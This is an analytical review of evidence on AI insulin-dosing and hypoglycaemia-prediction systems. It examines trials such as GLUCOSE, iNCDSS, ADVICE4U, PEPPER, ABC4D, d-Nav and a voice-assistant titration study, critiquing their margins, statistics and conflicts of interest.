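*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to real records. It evaluates GLUCOSE, a learned model that recommends an insulin dose every hour on the first day after heart surgery. The researchers trained the model on 5,228 patients from a Boston hospital, then tested it on 920 others from the same hospital and 649 from a database covering 208 American hospitals. Only about one in seven of the Boston patients had diabetes, because the stress of surgery raises glucose in many people without diabetes.

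The model learns to estimate the range of results each dose might have, not only the average, because a dose that usually works may occasionally cause severely low blood sugar. It also gives lower scores to doses that doctors rarely gave in similar situations, because the records contain little evidence about them.

Simple matching, as in the example, leaves too few matches when there is a new decision every hour. In the Boston test data, doctors gave exactly the dose GLUCOSE recommended 27.3% of the time. If those matches fell at random, only about 2% of three-hour stretches would match throughout, and almost no patient's whole day would. Desman and colleagues therefore used fitted Q evaluation, which uses a second model to estimate the value of giving a dose to a patient in a particular condition. The estimate adds the score for the next hour to a discounted estimate of later scores if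 GLUCOSE chooses every later dose, and the calculation is repeated to refine the estimates. The result is still a prediction, and it still depends on the records containing the doctors' reasons.

| Estimated score (higher is better) | GLUCOSE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Boston test patients | 0.0 | −1.29 |
| Patients from other hospitals | −0.63 | −1.02 |

Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and picked the one that did best on the Boston test patients, so some of its lead there is probably luck. The lead shrank from 1.29 to 0.39 on data from the other hospitals, which they had not used to choose the model. This fairer test was still limited, because the team had to exclude 4,838 patients whose drug records were unclear. They found that GLUCOSE would have given the excluded patients similar doses, but this doesn't show that those doses would have suited them.

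The score also favours the model's approach. An hour at 140 to 180 mg/dL earns 0.2 points, an hour below 70 or at 220 and above loses 1 point, and values in between are scored on a sliding scale. A reading of 100 mg/dL loses 0.49 points and a reading of 200 loses 0.40, although the paper defines 70 to 180 as appropriate control. The scoring has a rationale, since guidance for critically ill patients recommends 140 to 180. But GLUCOSE gave less insulin than the doctors whenever glucose was below 180, so part of its estimated benefit probably comes from letting glucose run higher than the doctors did. The score does not measure infections, deaths or length of stay.

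Desman and colleagues also found that patients spent the most time in range when their doctors' doses matched the model's. This is weak evidence that following the model helps. When a patient is stable, the doctor and the model may both choose little or no insulin, and glucose stays in range regardless of which of them doses harder cases better.

### Judging doses with hindsight

Two senior endocrinologists chose hourly doses for ten patients from each dataset, and the average of their doses became the reference standard. They saw the whole record, including the doses the patients had received and the glucose levels that followed, whereas GLUCOSE used only the information available at each hour. In the Boston data, the average error was 0.9 units an hour for GLUCOSE and 1.97 for the doctors who had treated the patients. In the other hospitals' data, the errors were 1.90 and 2.24 units respectively.

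Hindsight gives a better reference, but it puts the treating doctors at a disadvantage because they had to choose without knowing what would happen next. GLUCOSE also lacked this information, but it had the advantage of starting each hour from the glucose level that the doctors' doses had produced. If it recommended too little insulin at 2 p.m., the resulting high glucose would not appear at 3 p.m., because the record continued with the doctors' dose. Any test on past records has this limitation when one dose affects the next decision.

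The average dose in the Boston database was 2.2 units an hour. If the endocrinologists' doses averaged about the same, a program that never recommended insulin would have been wrong by about 2.2 units an hour, not much worse than GLUCOSE's error of 1.90 in the other hospitals' data.

Six more clinicians then chose doses for the same 20 patients, also with the full record. In the Boston data, senior intensive-care doctors were off by 0.82 units, junior doctors by 1.15 and nurse practitioners by 1.23. None of these differed significantly from GLUCOSE's 0.90. That is a good result for a program that, unlike the clinicians, had no hindsight, but a test on ten patients could easily miss a real difference. Two other senior intensive-care doctors rated all the dosing plans without knowing who had made them, and judged GLUCOSE's at least as safe and effective as the human plans. Judging by their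 initials, all ten clinicians were co-authors of the paper, so the blinding of the last two was especially useful.

Desman and colleagues propose running GLUCOSE silently in a hospital before any trial, so that it makes recommendations on live data but no one acts on them. Another learned dosing system, described in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), has already been tested on past cases and then in a small trial with patients.

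### Predicting a low instead of choosing a dose

Old records give a fairer test of programs that only predict glucose than of programs that recommend doses. If nobody saw a prediction, it can't have changed what happened, so researchers can compare it directly with the patient's next glucose readings. They don't have to guess the effect of a dose the patient never received.

Amanda Momenzadeh and colleagues at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles published a model of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2026. It estimates whether a hospital patient will have hypoglycaemia within 24 hours. The team developed it on 143,124 adult admissions to three hospitals between 2014 and 2025. It uses a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes events in order. The network analyses five days of drugs, laboratory results, diet orders and meals eaten, in four-hour blocks.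 According to The Pathologist's *AI Model Predicts Inpatient Hypoglycemia* (2026), the model updates its predictions every four hours for patients on glucose-lowering treatment and did better than simpler models.

HealthDay's *Model IDs Inpatients at Risk for Hypoglycemia Within 24 Hours* (2026) reports that the model had a precision of 0.23, meaning that 23% of its alarms were right, and a recall of 0.44, meaning that it caught 44% of lows. For every 100 lows, it would miss 56 and raise about 191 alarms, 147 of them false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how staff respond to an alarm. An extra glucose test is a small burden, but cutting insulin after all 147 false alarms would leave some patients with high glucose.

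Some of the false alarms may have been good predictions. If a nurse notices that a patient isn't eating and prevents low blood sugar by giving them juice, the warning looks wrong in the record.

The team also ran the model daily on live hospital records, and its performance held steady. That is a harder test than old data, because live records can be incomplete when the model runs. But all the data came from one health system. The Pathologist reports that the researchers want tests elsewhere and studies of whether using the model reduces hypoglycaemia.

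Cedars-Sinai's news release, *AI Tool Predicts Low Blood Sugar in Hospital Patients*, estimates that the tool could prevent three to four cases a day at a large hospital. The model's recall is 0.44, meaning it catches 44% of cases. To prevent three to four a day, a hospital would need to have seven to nine cases a day if staff prevented every one the model caught, and about twice as many if they prevented half. Cedars-Sinai has applied for patents on the model that name three of the researchers as inventors.

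## Do patients do as well under a system as under a specialist?

To measure how a system's advice affects patients, researchers have to use it to treat some patients and have specialists treat others. The most direct comparison of this kind was done in Shanghai. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested iNCDSS, a machine-learning system that reads a hospital patient's records and recommends insulin doses for the next 24 hours. The system had already matched senior doctors in a test on old records, and a small trial had shown that it could work on a ward.

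### Five days in three hospitals

Three hospitals recruited 149 adults with type 2 diabetes who had come in to get their glucose under control. They averaged 64 years of age, with an average HbA1c of 9.0%. Endocrinologists chose each patient's type of insulin treatment, and everyone spent a day on insulin before the comparison. The trial then randomly assigned 75 patients to iNCDSS and 74 to three senior doctors, each with more than ten years in endocrinology. For five days, the program or the senior doctors adjusted the doses using fingerstick readings taken before meals and at bedtime. A doctor reviewed the program's recommendations on each morning round and could change them.

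Everyone also wore a glucose sensor to measure the results, but neither the patients nor the doctors used its readings to guide treatment. The patients did not know which group they were in, though the doctors did.

Time in range averaged 76.4% with the program and 73.6% with the senior doctors. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, which Ying and colleagues defined to include any reading below 40 mg/dL.

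### What a margin of six points means

The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.33), but that alone doesn't show the program is as good as the doctors, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. A noninferiority trial addresses this by setting a margin, the largest shortfall the researchers will accept. In the Shanghai trial, the margin was 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day.

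The researchers then calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The system passes if the whole interval lies above −6 points. After adjustment for hospital and starting HbA1c, the difference was 2.7 points in the program's favour, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The program therefore passed, but because the interval includes zero, the trial did not show that it was better.

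The width of the interval depends on the number of patients and how much their results vary. With sensor data from 74 patients in one group and 70 in the other, and a standard deviation of about 16.6 points, the standard error is about 2.8 points. The interval extends about twice that far on each side of the estimate. The table compares the actual result with three invented ones.

| Difference (program minus doctors) | 95% interval | Verdict |
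|---|---|---|
| +2.7 points, the actual result | −2.7 to +8.0 | Passes, but not shown to be better |
| +7 points | +1.6 to +12.4 | Passes, and is better |
| −1 point | −6.4 to +4.4 | Fails, though the program may be just as good |
| −4 points, in a trial of more than 4,000 people | −5 to −3 | Passes, though it is reliably worse |

The last row shows why the choice of margin matters. Ying and colleagues based their calculations on earlier studies, in which time in range averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 12 points, but they give no clinical reason in the paper for choosing a margin of 6 points. HealthPartners' *AGP Report* (2025), a sample of the glucose summaries that clinics use, describes each 5-point increase in time in range as clinically beneficial. By that standard, a program could reduce patients' time in range by a clinically meaningful amount and still pass. The actual result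 was better than the margin required, since the lower end of the interval was a loss of 2.7 points, or 39 minutes a day.

The program was also a little lucky to pass. Patients varied more than the researchers had expected, so a program exactly as good as the doctors would have had only about a 58% chance of passing, rather than the planned 80%. This one passed comfortably because its patients happened to do slightly better than the doctors' patients.

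The margin applied only to time in range, and Ying and colleagues treat the low-glucose results as exploratory. Patients spent 3.3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL with the program and 3.1% with the doctors. The interval for the difference runs from 1.3 points less to 1.8 points more, so the program could plausibly have added up to 26 minutes a day in that band. Both averages are well above the 1% limit that the American Diabetes Association sets for older adults. Many of these patients were in their sixties or older, so matching the specialists on lows was perhaps not a demanding enough goal.

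### How much of the result belongs to the program?

Anything that makes the two groups more alike makes a noninferiority trial easier to pass, including patients not getting their assigned treatment. In a trial that looks for a benefit, the same lapses tend to hide it. Researchers therefore usually repeat a noninferiority analysis with only the patients who completed the trial as planned. Ying and colleagues did so with 68 patients in each group and got a result consistent with the main analysis.

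But by design, both groups received much of the same care. Everyone got standard meals at the usual times, though they could also eat snacks, and their other diabetes drugs stayed the same during the five days. Endocrinologists had also chosen the type of insulin treatment for both groups before the program gave any advice. These shared conditions probably explain part of the good control, but the trial had no third group with unchanged doses to show how much.

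The trial compared a program plus a doctor with a doctor alone, and doctors adopted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations (98.9%). The advice was presumably sensible most of the time, since doctors on an endocrinology ward would notice a wildly wrong dose, but they may also have got used to approving it. A test on paper cases that included a few wrong doses could distinguish between these explanations. If even one of the eight rejected recommendations would have caused severe low blood sugar, the doctors were partly responsible for the absence of such episodes.

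The evidence that the program saves specialists' time is a questionnaire in which ten doctors gave it 4.2 out of 5 on that point.

The paper identifies the three senior doctors in the control group only by the initials Q.Y., L.W. and H.Y., which match three of its authors, Qian Yang, Liming Wu and Hongmei Yan. If they are the same people, the doctors the program was compared with had an interest in its success, and they knew which patients were theirs. There is no sign that they treated patients carelessly, and their patients' 73.6% is above the usual goal of 70%. Doctors who know they are being compared with a computer may even try harder.

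Three doctors are also a small sample of specialists. In Nimri's 2018 survey, 26 doctors often disagreed about insulin for the same patients, so another three might have got noticeably better or worse results. The confidence interval mainly reflects variation among patients rather than among doctors.

The patients were easier to treat than many on a general ward. The trial excluded people with infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and people who had surgery during their stay. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it also did not cover patients on steroids or nutritional support, or those whose glucose was high because of acute illness. Such patients' insulin needs can change within a day, and a doctor outside endocrinology would most want help when those needs are changing.

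### Six months with young people on pumps

The main earlier trial, ADVICE4U, lasted much longer, at six months, and tested Advisor Pro, the program in the pump surveys. Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*. The trial ran at seven centres in the United States, Germany, Israel and Slovenia. The 108 participants in the analysis were 10 to 21 years old, had type 1 diabetes and wore both an insulin pump and a glucose sensor. Every three weeks, half got new pump settings from the program and half got them from specialists. A doctor approved the program's settings remotely before patients received them by text message, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Important discovery in diabetes treatment* (2020).

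The table combines results from Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020) and the NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020), the trial team's own announcement.

| | Advisor Pro (54 people) | Specialists (54 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 1.3% | 1.0% |
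| Change in HbA1c, in percentage points | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| Severe events | 0 | 3 |

The program was noninferior to the specialists on both time in range and time below 54 mg/dL. All three severe events, two cases of severe hypoglycaemia and one of diabetic ketoacidosis, occurred in the specialists' group. This is weak evidence that the program is safer, because if the two were equally safe, all three events would still occur in that group about one time in eight. In the sensor data, which are much more plentiful, the specialists' patients did slightly better on both measures.

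The NextDREAM Consortium reported that HbA1c fell significantly under the program, while the fall under the specialists was not significant. The two changes differ by only 0.13 points and their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that the program did better. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review by Jacobsen, Sherr and colleagues (2023), reports no difference in HbA1c between the groups. Three members of the review team had worked on the trial, but the review still notes that the trial's report did not describe how the researchers generated the random sequence or concealed the assignments. Patients and staff knew who was getting the program's advice.

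The consortium's announcement gives p-values for the noninferiority tests but not the margin, which can be estimated roughly from them. The p-value for time in range was below one in ten million, so the observed difference of −1.4 points must lie at least 5.2 standard errors above the noninferiority limit. The Shanghai trial was planned using a standard deviation of 12 points, a figure based partly on ADVICE4U itself. With 54 people in each group, that gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a margin of about 1.4 + 5.2 × 2.3, or 13 points. If the analysis adjusted for patients' starting glucose and so cut the standard error by a third, the margin would be about 9 points, which is more than two hours a day. Both estimates are wider than the Shanghai trial's 6-point margin.

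The program might still have narrowly passed a stricter test. With the larger standard error, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +3 points.

The specialists also may not have helped much. Over six months, their young patients' HbA1c fell by 0.19 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.49 to a rise of 0.11, so their adjustments may have done nothing. If so, matching the specialists doesn't show that the program works, because a program that left every setting alone might also have passed. The Shanghai trial is stronger on this point. An HbA1c of 9.0% corresponds to an average glucose of about 212 mg/dL, and during the trial the averages were 140 with the program and 144 with the doctors, so the treatment on those wards was clearly working overall.

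Both ADVICE4U groups also finished far below the 70% goal for time in range. Teenagers often miss meal boluses, and good pump settings can't make up for that, which probably limited what either the program or the specialists could achieve.

The Leona M. and Harry B. Helmsley Charitable Trust funded ADVICE4U through DreaMed Diabetes, which makes the program and had a lot to gain from the result. A later review, *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, points out that the algorithm's details are not fully public. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a later version would behave like the one in the trial.

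### Harms too rare or too slow to appear

None of the 75 people who used iNCDSS had severe hypoglycaemia, but a small trial without cases cannot rule out a real risk, as with the Lübeck pocket computer. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not happened in n patients, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/n. For the 75 iNCDSS users, that limit is 3/75, or 4%.

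The rule comes from the chance that no patient in the trial has a severe low. If each patient had a 4% risk, the chance that all 75 avoided one would be 0.96 to the power of 75, or about 5%. Higher risks would make that result even less likely, so researchers conventionally rule them out. Lower risks remain possible, so a hospital that treated 1,000 similar patients a year could have up to 40 severe lows without contradicting the trial.

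*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. Doctors might worry most about people who are new to insulin, and 30 of the 75 had been taking only tablets before the trial. For those 30, the limit is about 10%.

The senior doctors' patients had no severe lows either, so the limit for them is almost the same and the trial can't show which group was safer. If specialists caused a severe low in 1% of patients and a program in 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ADVICE4U has the same problem over a longer period. The program's group had no severe events among 54 people, so its true rate could be as high as 3/54 in six months. The specialists' group had that same rate if its three events happened to three different people. Like the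 second POIRO trial, ADVICE4U also excluded people at high risk. Its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of the Dreamed Advisor Pro for Automated Insulin Pump Setting Adjustments*, excludes anyone with severe hypoglycaemia in the previous six months.

Neither trial was long enough to measure damage to the eyes and kidneys, but the link between time in range and eye disease allows a rough estimate of the risk to the eyes. According to the Center for Health Care Strategies (2024), an analysis of the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial found that each 10-point reduction in time in range was associated with a 64% higher risk of worsening eye disease in type 1 diabetes. If the relation were causal and held at every level, a lasting loss of 6 points would raise the risk by about 35%, and a loss of 2.7 points by about 14%. These are big assumptions, and five days in hospital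 can't show whether any difference would last. Still, the estimates suggest that a margin of 6 points is generous for a treatment that people may use for decades.

### Clinics with fewer specialists

The specialists in both trials gave better care than most patients get. ADVICE4U's doctors worked at centres such as Yale and the Joslin Diabetes Center in Boston, and they adjusted settings much more often than patients usually see a doctor. A program that does about as well as these specialists could therefore improve on most patients' usual care. Suppose patients at a local hospital spend 60% of the time in range and would spend 74% under specialists. A program that falls at most 3 points short of the specialists would still bring those patients to at least 71%.

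That calculation assumes the program would do as well in the local hospital as it did in the trial. In Shanghai, it got regular fingerstick readings, which the meter sent automatically to the hospital's records. On a busier ward, a nurse might take a reading after the meal instead of before it, and the program would then treat a normal rise as a reason for more insulin. The doctor confirming the dose might also know less about diabetes and be less likely to catch the mistake. Stuart Weinzimer, a Yale physician who worked on ADVICE4U, told Healio that the program could help clinicians with little experience of pumps and sensors. Those clinicians may well have the most to gain, but the trial did not include them.

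A trial comparing a system with usual care in ordinary clinics would answer the question, but newer research does not yet include one. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, all from 2020 to 2025, found in a search up to 24 July 2026. Only the Shanghai trial compared a system with senior specialists. The review concludes that AI does not consistently outperform experts. It omits ADVICE4U, so its list of trials is incomplete.

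Two studies from 2026 evaluated systems but did not compare them with specialists. Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*, used software to guide insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes but had no control group. The University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 30 people, but the comparison group adjusted their own insulin instead of having a clinician choose their doses.

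## Do the systems help people who set their own insulin doses?

In both trials that compared a program with specialists, a doctor checked the program's doses or settings before they took effect. People who inject insulin at home usually have no such check, so researchers compare these systems with what the person would otherwise rely on, such as an ordinary bolus calculator or a clinic visit every few months. In type 1 diabetes, most systems have not done better than these alternatives.

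### Three trials in type 1 diabetes without a gain

InControl Advice is a phone app for people with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin. It calculates boluses from glucose-monitor readings, warns of coming lows, and advises on exercise and bedtime snacks. Every two weeks it recalculates the person's dose settings from a month of data. *Impact of a Novel Diabetes Support System on a Cohort of Individuals* (Bisio, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a 12-week trial at three American centres, in which 57 people used the app and 23 did not. Time in range rose from 53.3% to 57.7% with the app and from 54.9% to 58.2% without it.

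Bisio and colleagues point out that the rise was statistically significant only in the app group, but that group was two and a half times as large, so a similar rise reached significance more easily. The two rises differ by only 1.1 points. The 95% interval for that difference, estimated from the published p-values, runs from roughly 5 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit either.

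Everyone in the trial, with or without the app, also started on a new glucose monitor, a pen that records doses and a longer-acting basal insulin. About half had never used a monitor before. HbA1c fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points in both groups, and the new equipment and insulin probably caused most of the drop.

The other two systems, PEPPER and ABC4D, are bolus calculators that adapt to the user through case-based reasoning, matching each new meal to similar past meals. According to the trial's registry entry, *Clinical Assessment of a Novel Advanced Bolus Calculator for Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), ABC4D compares meals by time of day, glucose, grams of carbohydrate, how fast the carbohydrate is absorbed, and any exercise within four hours of the meal.

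Suppose the person from the bolus example, who takes 1 unit per 10 g, eats 60 g at dinner after a run. An ordinary calculator suggests 6 units for the meal, and two hours later their glucose is 60 mg/dL. An adaptive calculator stores this case (dinner, exercise, a ratio of 10 g, low glucose afterward) and changes the ratio to, say, 1 unit per 12 g. When they eat the same dinner after their next run, it finds the stored case and suggests 5 units. On a day without exercise, it still suggests 6 units for that dinner.

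Learning from past meals takes a lot of clean examples. In the PEPPER trial, clinicians reviewed the stored meals twice a week and discarded any where the person had eaten or injected again within five hours, because nobody could then tell which dose had caused what. They also discarded snacks, and meals eaten with more than 4 units of insulin on board. A typical participant logged four meals a day, of which 46% survived the review, or about 155 over 12 weeks. PEPPER sorts these by time of day, absorption, activity, alcohol, stress, fever and several other factors, so a combination such as a large dinner with wine after a long walk might turn up only once or twice in a participant's 12 weeks. People who snack, whose glucose is often the hardest to manage, supply the fewest usable cases.

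Avari, Leal and colleagues, in *Safety and feasibility of the PEPPER adaptive bolus advisor and safety system*, compared PEPPER with a standard calculator in 54 people in London and Girona, some of them on insulin pumps. Each person was meant to use each system for 12 weeks, in random order. Time in range was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% with the standard calculator, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The team had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10.7 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a bolus calculator. The trial then lost much of its statistical power when the pump's manufacturer left the market and ten people had to stop. Only 34 finished both periods. The trial would probably have missed a true gain of 4 points, even though a gain of that size would be worthwhile.

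The ABC4D trial is less encouraging. *Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* (2023) reports results for 33 of the 37 people in a similar crossover trial. Daytime time in range rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the same app's ordinary calculator (p = 0.53).

Participants also accepted fewer of ABC4D's meal doses, 78.7% against 93.5% for the ordinary calculator, and cut the dose by more when they overruled it. The researchers suggest that overruling the doses made the system less effective, which is plausible. But ABC4D's doses may also have often been wrong, and the users right to reject them.

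### Did the people who followed the advice do better?

Bisio and colleagues scored each app user on how often they used the meal calculator, the bedtime advice and the exercise advice. Twenty of the 57 counted as active users, although the threshold was low. Active users spent more time in range than the others during the study, but they had also done so before they got the app.

| Time in range | Active users (20) | Other users (37) | Gap |
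|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 60.6% | 49.6% | 11.0 points |
| With the app | 65.7% | 53.4% | 12.3 points |

Of the 12-point difference in the bottom row, 11 points were there before people used the app, so that row alone overstates the app's effect. The active users worked harder at avoiding high and low glucose and expected more from the technology.

Bisio and colleagues put more weight on time spent with low glucose, which fell by 2.6 percentage points among active users and 0.6 among the rest. They take this as a sign that better results depend on using the system, not just having access to it. But the active users started with more lows (a median of 5.5% of the time, against 3%), so they had more room to improve, and unusually high measurements tend to be followed by lower ones whatever people do. Bisio and colleagues acknowledge that these users might have improved without the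 app. The study can't test this because nobody knows which of the 23 people in the comparison group would have been active users.

The Oregon program that learned from simulated patients had the same problem. Its developers built it into a phone app called DailyDose. In *Assessment of a Decision Support System for Adults with Type 1 Diabetes*, Castle, Wilson and colleagues (2022) gave the app to 25 adults for eight weeks, with no comparison group. Time in range in the last two weeks did not differ significantly from the two weeks before they started. In an analysis the team had not planned in advance, time in range was 6.3 points higher (interval 2.5 to 10.1) when people followed more than half of the recommendations than when they followed half or fewer.

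The link between following the advice and better glucose control could arise even if the advice doesn't work. In a quiet week with regular meals, it is easy both to follow an app and to keep glucose in range. In a week with flu, a deadline and a birthday, both are hard. Glucose control can also affect whether people follow the advice, since someone who has just had a bad low after taking it has more reason to reject it than someone whose glucose is going well.

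Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but people then decide for themselves whether to comply, so a comparison based on that decision is no longer randomized. It is safer to keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who stopped using the app after a week. This also estimates what a clinic needs to know, which is the average result across all the patients it gives the system to, even if only a third of them will use it regularly. The review of seven trials by Rodrigues and colleagues lists user acceptance as an important determinant of effectiveness. The evidence from these trials fits that view about as well as it fits the reverse, that people accept advice that is already working.

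### The trial that did find a benefit

Kobayati and colleagues at McGill University recruited 84 adults who injected insulin and had an HbA1c of 7.5% or more. Everyone got the same glucose sensors and phone app, which had a bolus calculator. For half of them, an algorithm also revised the basal dose and mealtime settings once a week, so the comparison isolates the effect of those revisions.

The algorithm uses the past week's glucose, meals and doses to fit a model of how the person's body handles insulin. It then estimates which doses would have worked best that week and recommends moving only part of the way towards them. If someone takes 20 units of basal insulin and the estimate is 26, it might recommend 23, or 21 if the model fitted the week's data poorly. A separate rule makes the advice more cautious when glucose after meals has been running low. Once a setting had changed by more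 than 30%, a clinician on the study team had to approve it. Clinicians approved all 50 of these changes without altering them.

After 12 weeks, HbA1c had fallen from 8.6% to 8.1% with the algorithm and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. The difference was 0.40 points, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.75. Much of this difference came from fewer people getting worse with the algorithm. HbA1c rose by half a point or more in only 2% of the algorithm group, compared with 21% of the comparison group. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. The algorithm raised both basal and mealtime doses for 12 people, lowered both for 11, and raised one while lowering the other for the remaining 19.

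The sensors, however, showed no difference between the groups in time in, above or below range. A fall of 0.40 points in HbA1c corresponds to an average glucose about 12 mg/dL lower, which should show up in three months of readings.

Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial may have been too small to detect a change in sensor measures, which vary a lot in people who inject basal insulin once a day. They add that the sensors were an early model with known inaccuracies. Eight participants shared data from a newer sensor worn at the same time, and the study sensor gave more low readings and fewer high ones than the newer one.

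How the trial measured the two outcomes probably matters as much. Each person had an HbA1c result from before the trial, so the analysis could adjust for their starting level. The researchers had no sensor readings from before the trial, so they could only compare the two groups' readings during it, and large differences between people would hide a modest effect. The sensor figures also cover all 12 weeks, including the early ones when the algorithm had barely changed anything, whereas a final HbA1c gives more weight to recent weeks.

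The HbA1c result may be partly luck. The lower end of its interval is close to zero, and even if none of the systems tested in the four randomised trials worked, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one trial showed a significant benefit. The team that built the system also ran the trial, and everyone involved knew who was getting the algorithm. Their hopes could not easily change a laboratory HbA1c measurement, but people who know they are getting the new treatment may manage their diabetes more carefully.

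Other differences might also explain why this system succeeded where the others failed. The most obvious is that its patients had more to gain, since HbA1c averaged 8.6% at McGill and between 7.4% and 7.7% in the other three trials. Most of them (76%) already used a sensor regularly, and they kept their own insulin, so a new device or drug was less likely to hide the effect of the advice. PEPPER and ABC4D adjusted only boluses, so if the basal dose was wrong, the bolus advice had to compensate for it.

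The McGill app also required less of its users than InControl Advice, which depended on people announcing their meals, counting carbohydrate and requesting advice. Pen records from 24 InControl Advice participants showed that they took 13% of mealtime boluses late and missed 14%. The McGill app could be used by people who take a fixed dose at each meal, about two in five of its participants, and it sent its advice in one notification a week. Participants overrode 41 of the 504 weekly recommendations, or 8%. This rate isn't comparable with ABC4D's 21%, which counts refusals of single mealtime doses, because someone could accept every weekly change to their settings and still inject less than the calculator suggested at a meal.

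### One dose a day in type 2 diabetes

Many people with type 2 diabetes who use insulin take only basal insulin, once a day. Advising them is much simpler than advising someone with type 1, because there is only one dose to set and their glucose before breakfast the next morning shows fairly directly whether it was right.

PANDIT, a website from a university hospital in Amsterdam, looks like a glucose diary. Patients log in at least every three days, enter their morning readings and current dose, and get a recommended dose. In *Safety and usability evaluation of a web-based insulin self-titration system* (2013), Simon, Holleman and colleagues first watched four patients and three diabetes nurses think aloud as they used it. This exposed 17 problems, most of them about a layout that did not make clear which boxes patients had to fill in to get advice. A physician and a usability expert judged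 that none posed a high risk to safety. But a fault that affects one patient in ten would probably not have affected any of the four patients in the test.

Ten patients then used PANDIT at home for four weeks, and the researchers compared its advice with that of diabetes nurses. The two differed in 27 of 74 cases (36.5%). A panel of physicians reviewed those 27 and considered one unsafe. The team said a small change to the program's rules would correct it.

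The panel's review is more useful than the 36.5% figure, since most of the differences were harmless. But one unsafe recommendation in 74 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and at that rate a person who gets advice twice a week would receive unsafe advice every couple of months. The panel also reviewed only the cases where the nurse and the program disagreed, so it would have missed any mistake that both made. The study did not test whether PANDIT improves glucose control. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Web-based Insulin Titration* lists a later trial of that question, with 73 patients, as completed.

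The d-Nav trial tested glucose control. *Automated insulin dosing guidance to optimise insulin management in patients* describes d-Nav as a handheld glucose meter that finds patterns in the readings and works out the next insulin dose. Richard Bergenstal and colleagues randomly assigned 181 people with type 2 diabetes at three centres, 93 to d-Nav with support from health professionals and 88 to the support alone, according to Physician's Weekly (2019). Over six months, HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage points from 8.7% in the d-Nav group and by 0.3 from 8.5% in the group given support alone, according to NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*. Hypoglycaemia was about as frequent in both groups.

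The extra insulin explains most of this. Medicine Matters reports that the average daily dose rose from 0.77 to 1.24 units per kilogram with d-Nav, and from 0.71 to 0.76 without it. For a 90 kg person, that is a rise from 69 to 112 units with d-Nav and from 64 to 68 without it. The d-Nav group also gained more weight, 2.3% compared with 0.7%. Three people with d-Nav and two without had severe hypoglycaemia, too few to say whether the risks differ. Commentators on the trial asked what would happen in patients already at high risk of hypoglycaemia.

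Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested a voice interface in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*. At four Stanford primary care clinics, 16 people with type 2 diabetes got a smart speaker that asked them each day about their morning glucose and last dose, then told them what dose to take next. The check-in took about two minutes. Another 16 had their clinicians adjust the dose as usual. The artificial intelligence handled only the conversation, while fixed rules based on published titration schemes set the doses, using a protocol each patient's clinician had chosen beforehand. A product developed from the trial has since gained regulatory clearance.

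| After eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to reach the glucose goal | 15 days | more than 56 days |
| Reached glucose control | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Change in morning glucose | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
| Dose changes per person | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin doses taken, from logs | 83% | 50% |
| Non-severe lows | 11 | 10 |

These effects are large, and a few are probably inflated. Patients reported their own data, so someone in usual care who injected their insulin but forgot to fill in the online log would appear to have missed a dose. Forgetting the log would also hide episodes of low blood glucose. The voice assistant's users logged their data just by talking to it. The usual-care group also did unusually badly, with morning glucose rising by 23 mg/dL, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the benefit. Seven of the 39 people assigned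 to a group never completed enrolment.

Even so, the dose changes in the table offer a convincing explanation. People on usual care saw a diabetes professional 1.3 times on average in eight weeks, so their dose hardly changed, while the assistant adjusted its users' doses almost every week. The software therefore had more to add in type 2 diabetes than in type 1. In the type 1 trials, the comparison groups already had a sensor, a calculator or both, and people changed their doses several times a day.

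Neither trial can show that this requires software. Nayak and colleagues cite several studies in which patients safely adjusted their own basal insulin using simple written rules, though those patients needed teaching and follow-up. A third group given a printed titration table and an occasional phone call would show how much the device or the voice assistant adds.

### Why people turn advice down

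Users can refuse a recommendation for at least three reasons, each of which needs a different fix, so the acceptance rate is not simply a measure of their cooperation.

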